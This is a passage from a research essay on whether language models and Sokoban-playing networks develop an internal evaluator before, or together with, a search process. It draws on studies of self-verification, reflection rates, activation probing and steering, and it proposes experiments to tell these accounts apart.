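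Counting behaviours instead of words brings a different problem, because the result can depend on who or what labels them. Kou and colleagues had experts label 60 sentences from OLMo-3 before and after reinforcement learning. The rate of revisions rose from 1.3% to 15.9% by the experts' labels, but fell from 26.0% to 12.9% by those of one of two language-model judges. Gandhi and colleagues also used a language-model judge, as did *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025), which applied similar categories to other base models. Their comparisons of how often models check are therefore less certain than the differences in accuracy.

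Much of the checking that models write down doesn't change their answers. Across eight reasoning models, *First Try Matters* (2025) found that over 90% of reflections confirmed the answer the model already had, and that corrections usually made up less than 2%. *Efficient Reasoning Through Suppression of Self-Affirmation Reflections in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes a final check that models make after giving the correct answer. Chen and colleagues call such passages "fake verification" and attribute them to the models' limited ability to judge their own work.

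A high rate of confirmation doesn't prove that the checks do nothing, though. If a model's first answer is right 90 times out of 100, a perfect checker would also confirm 90 answers and change at most 10. The better test is how often a check changes a wrong answer. Reflections can also help as training data. *First Try Matters* reports that models fine-tuned on solutions with more reflections became more accurate than models trained on the same number of tokens with fewer reflections.

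### A network that learned to plan in Sokoban

A language model can search by writing out its attempts, but a network that only outputs moves has to do any searching internally. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studied such a network in Sokoban. The network learned from 250 million moves on four-box boards and had no built-in simulator or search procedure. It ran its layers three times before each move and carried its internal state over to the next.

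Bush and colleagues trained linear probes to predict, for every square, the direction from which the player would next step onto it and the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. Probes trained on the network's activations did far better than probes given only the board. The predicted directions usually formed routes from boxes to targets.

The network also used these plans. Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one, then added the probes' directions to the activations to favour the long one. Depending on the layer, this made the network take the long route in 90% to 99% of levels for the player's path and 56% to 81% for a box's path. With random directions of similar size, it took the long route in 28% to 34% and 4% to 32% of levels, respectively.

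The evidence that the network evaluates its plans is weaker. In some levels, the decoded plan first routed a box through a corridor where the player couldn't get behind it, then changed to a longer route. In others, the plan first sent two boxes to the same target, then switched one of them to a different target. Bush and colleagues call this suggestive of evaluation, but their probes decoded the plans, not a score for each plan.

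When Bush and colleagues gave the network extra time by holding the player still for five steps, the decoded plan became a better prediction of what the network would later do. They also built levels in which pushing the nearest box onto the nearest target would block a corridor. To solve at least half of these levels, the network needed no extra steps when the corridor was two squares long and three extra steps when it was 14 squares long. One would expect this if the plan grew backwards from the far end of the corridor.

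Bush and colleagues repeated the tests after every million moves during the first 50 million moves of training. The plan representations and the benefit from extra time appeared over the same early period. The network benefited reliably only once the plans in its last layer were well formed, but the tests showed no clear stage at which it had complete plans and couldn't use extra time to improve them. The probes may have missed early plans because they predict the network's own later moves, which are probably hard to predict while it still plays badly.

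Taufeeque and colleagues decoded a similar Sokoban network and found something closer to an evaluator. In their network, the activation that represents a proposed push also reflects how strongly the network favours it. The weights that extend a route also carry a negative signal back from obstacles, which erases the route. When two routes compete, the stronger one suppresses the weaker. When the researchers removed the connections responsible for this suppression, both routes stayed active.

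Taufeeque and colleagues compare these activations to a value function, but one that doesn't match the reward. The reward subtracts 0.1 points for each step, while the activations don't record a route's length. The network still tends to choose shorter routes because they connect a box to a target sooner, and the researchers used this to make it take the longer of two paths. The network also has an output trained to predict future reward. The researchers think this output probably works by counting the squares in the plan, in which case this evaluator depends on the plan instead of guiding it.

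### Four conditions for a usable evaluator

An evaluator that already exists can support a search only if it meets four conditions:

1. It scores the candidates that the system itself proposes.
2. It scores partial candidates, if the search has to choose between them.
3. Its output reaches the step that selects.
4. It stays accurate on candidates that the search has picked for their high scores.

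The table applies these conditions to the cases.

| Case | Own candidates | Partial candidates | Reaches selection | Survives selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B on Countdown | Yes | Roughly, but rarely needed | Yes | Probably |
| OLMo-2 during pretraining | Sometimes | Untested | Yes, when prompted with "Wait," | Untested |
| OLMo-3 before reinforcement learning | Untested | Yes | Untested | Untested |
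| Sokoban networks | Yes | Yes | Yes | To some extent |

Tests with planted errors probably overstate how well a model meets the first condition, because models tend to accept their own mistakes more readily than mistakes made by people or other models. Countdown largely avoids this problem because the check compares a result with a number in the prompt, and a gap in the model's knowledge is unlikely to affect both the attempt and the check.

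Countdown also makes the second condition easy to meet, because completing a candidate takes only a few operations. The comment in Qwen's output that 280 was too high is a rough judgment of an unfinished candidate, since subtracting or dividing by the remaining numbers could still lower the total. In Sokoban, a wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable, so the network has to compare routes before acting on one.

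The evidence on the third condition is strongest for Countdown and Sokoban, where altering the signal changed what the model did. For OLMo-3, Kou and colleagues recorded whether the word "wait" appeared, but not whether the model then corrected the error. It may not have, since many reflections only confirm an answer.

The fourth condition is the least tested, though it is the one that a long search strains most, by favouring errors the evaluator can't detect. Qwen's check in Countdown should stay reliable as long as its arithmetic is right, because a result either equals the target or doesn't. The Sokoban network still formed sensible plans on boards with five or six boxes, and it adjusted them when a new wall blocked a route. But on 200 levels where a tempting first push would block a corridor, it solved none without extra thinking time and the vast majority with it.

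Training a model on its own verdicts puts similar pressure on those verdicts. On Qi and colleagues' logic puzzles, the 4B model reached 44.1% after three rounds of this training, which was lower than after one round with true labels.

### Whether the evaluator and the search develop together

An evaluator that comes first would explain much of this evidence. A rival account is that the evaluator and the search grow together, each of them useful only with the other. A simple calculation shows how this could work. Suppose a model's first answer is right with probability p. With probability s, it writes a second, independent answer of the same quality and keeps whichever it prefers. When exactly one of the two is right, it prefers that one with probability a. Then

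gain in accuracy = s × 2p(1 − p) × (a − ½).

The middle factor is the chance that exactly one of the two answers is right. The model gains nothing if it never tries again (s = 0), however well it judges, or if it judges at random (a = ½), however often it tries again. But when s and a are both slightly above these levels, a reward for correct answers favours increasing both, and increasing one makes increasing the other more valuable. With p = 30%, a model that tries again 10% of the time and prefers the right answer 60% of the time gains 0.4 percentage points. One that always tries again and prefers the right answer 90% of the time gains 16.8 points.

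On this account, progress would start slowly and then speed up, which could look like Qwen's sudden change around step 30. The same formula also applies when the evaluator already exists. If a is already high, then from the start of training the reward favours trying again, and the model's judgment needn't improve. To tell the accounts apart, researchers therefore have to measure a before the model begins to try again.

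The cases support different views. The check in Qwen's base model supports the view that the evaluator came first. OLMo-3 gives some support both to that view and to the view that evaluation and search developed together, since its balanced accuracy was 64% before reinforcement learning and 74% after. The Sokoban network best fits joint development, because the weights that build routes also erase the bad ones, so no separate evaluator could have existed before the search began.

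A model can get better at solving problems without getting better at judging solutions, as Chen and colleagues' 1.5B model did. But they tested its judgment on finished answers, so it might still have learned checks that work only in the middle of a solution.

Qi and colleagues suggest that a model's own verdicts become useful for training once it solves about 30% of the puzzles, which would fit judging and solving developing together. But the 30% figure is the starting accuracy of the 4B model, the smallest that clearly benefited. The 1B model started much lower and barely improved, so the threshold could lie anywhere between their starting accuracies, and size may matter more than accuracy.

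A third explanation is imitation. Written reasoning contains attempts, judgments of those attempts and new attempts, so a model that learns to predict such text can learn to do all three at once. This may have happened in OLMo-3, whose accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 0.1% to 35.7% during the same training stage in which the word "wait" became common. Researchers would need checkpoints from before a model saw such text to find out whether it learned either judging or producing solutions before the other.

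A useful experiment would test the model's judgment and its search separately at every checkpoint. Researchers could have the model choose between pairs of its own answers, which measures its judgment even if it never tries again unprompted. They could also tell it truthfully which attempts had failed and see whether it then proposed better ones, which tests its search without relying on its judgment. If judgment comes first, the model should choose well before it starts trying again unprompted, and its choices should improve little afterwards. If the two develop together, both should improve over the same period.

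Researchers could also keep the attention heads that carry the Countdown check in Qwen2.5-3B switched off from the first step of reinforcement learning. If search developed just as quickly, the existing check wasn't necessary. They could also prime Llama with solutions that put "too high" and "too low" in random places. If these worked as well as solutions with the labels in the right places, the priming must have taught Llama only to keep trying, and its ability to compare results must have come from pretraining or from the reinforcement learning itself.

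Researchers could use Bush and colleagues' method of adding directions to the activations to insert an impossible route into an early checkpoint of a Sokoban network, before it forms routes of its own. If the network erased that route but left possible ones intact, it would have been able to evaluate routes before it could produce them.
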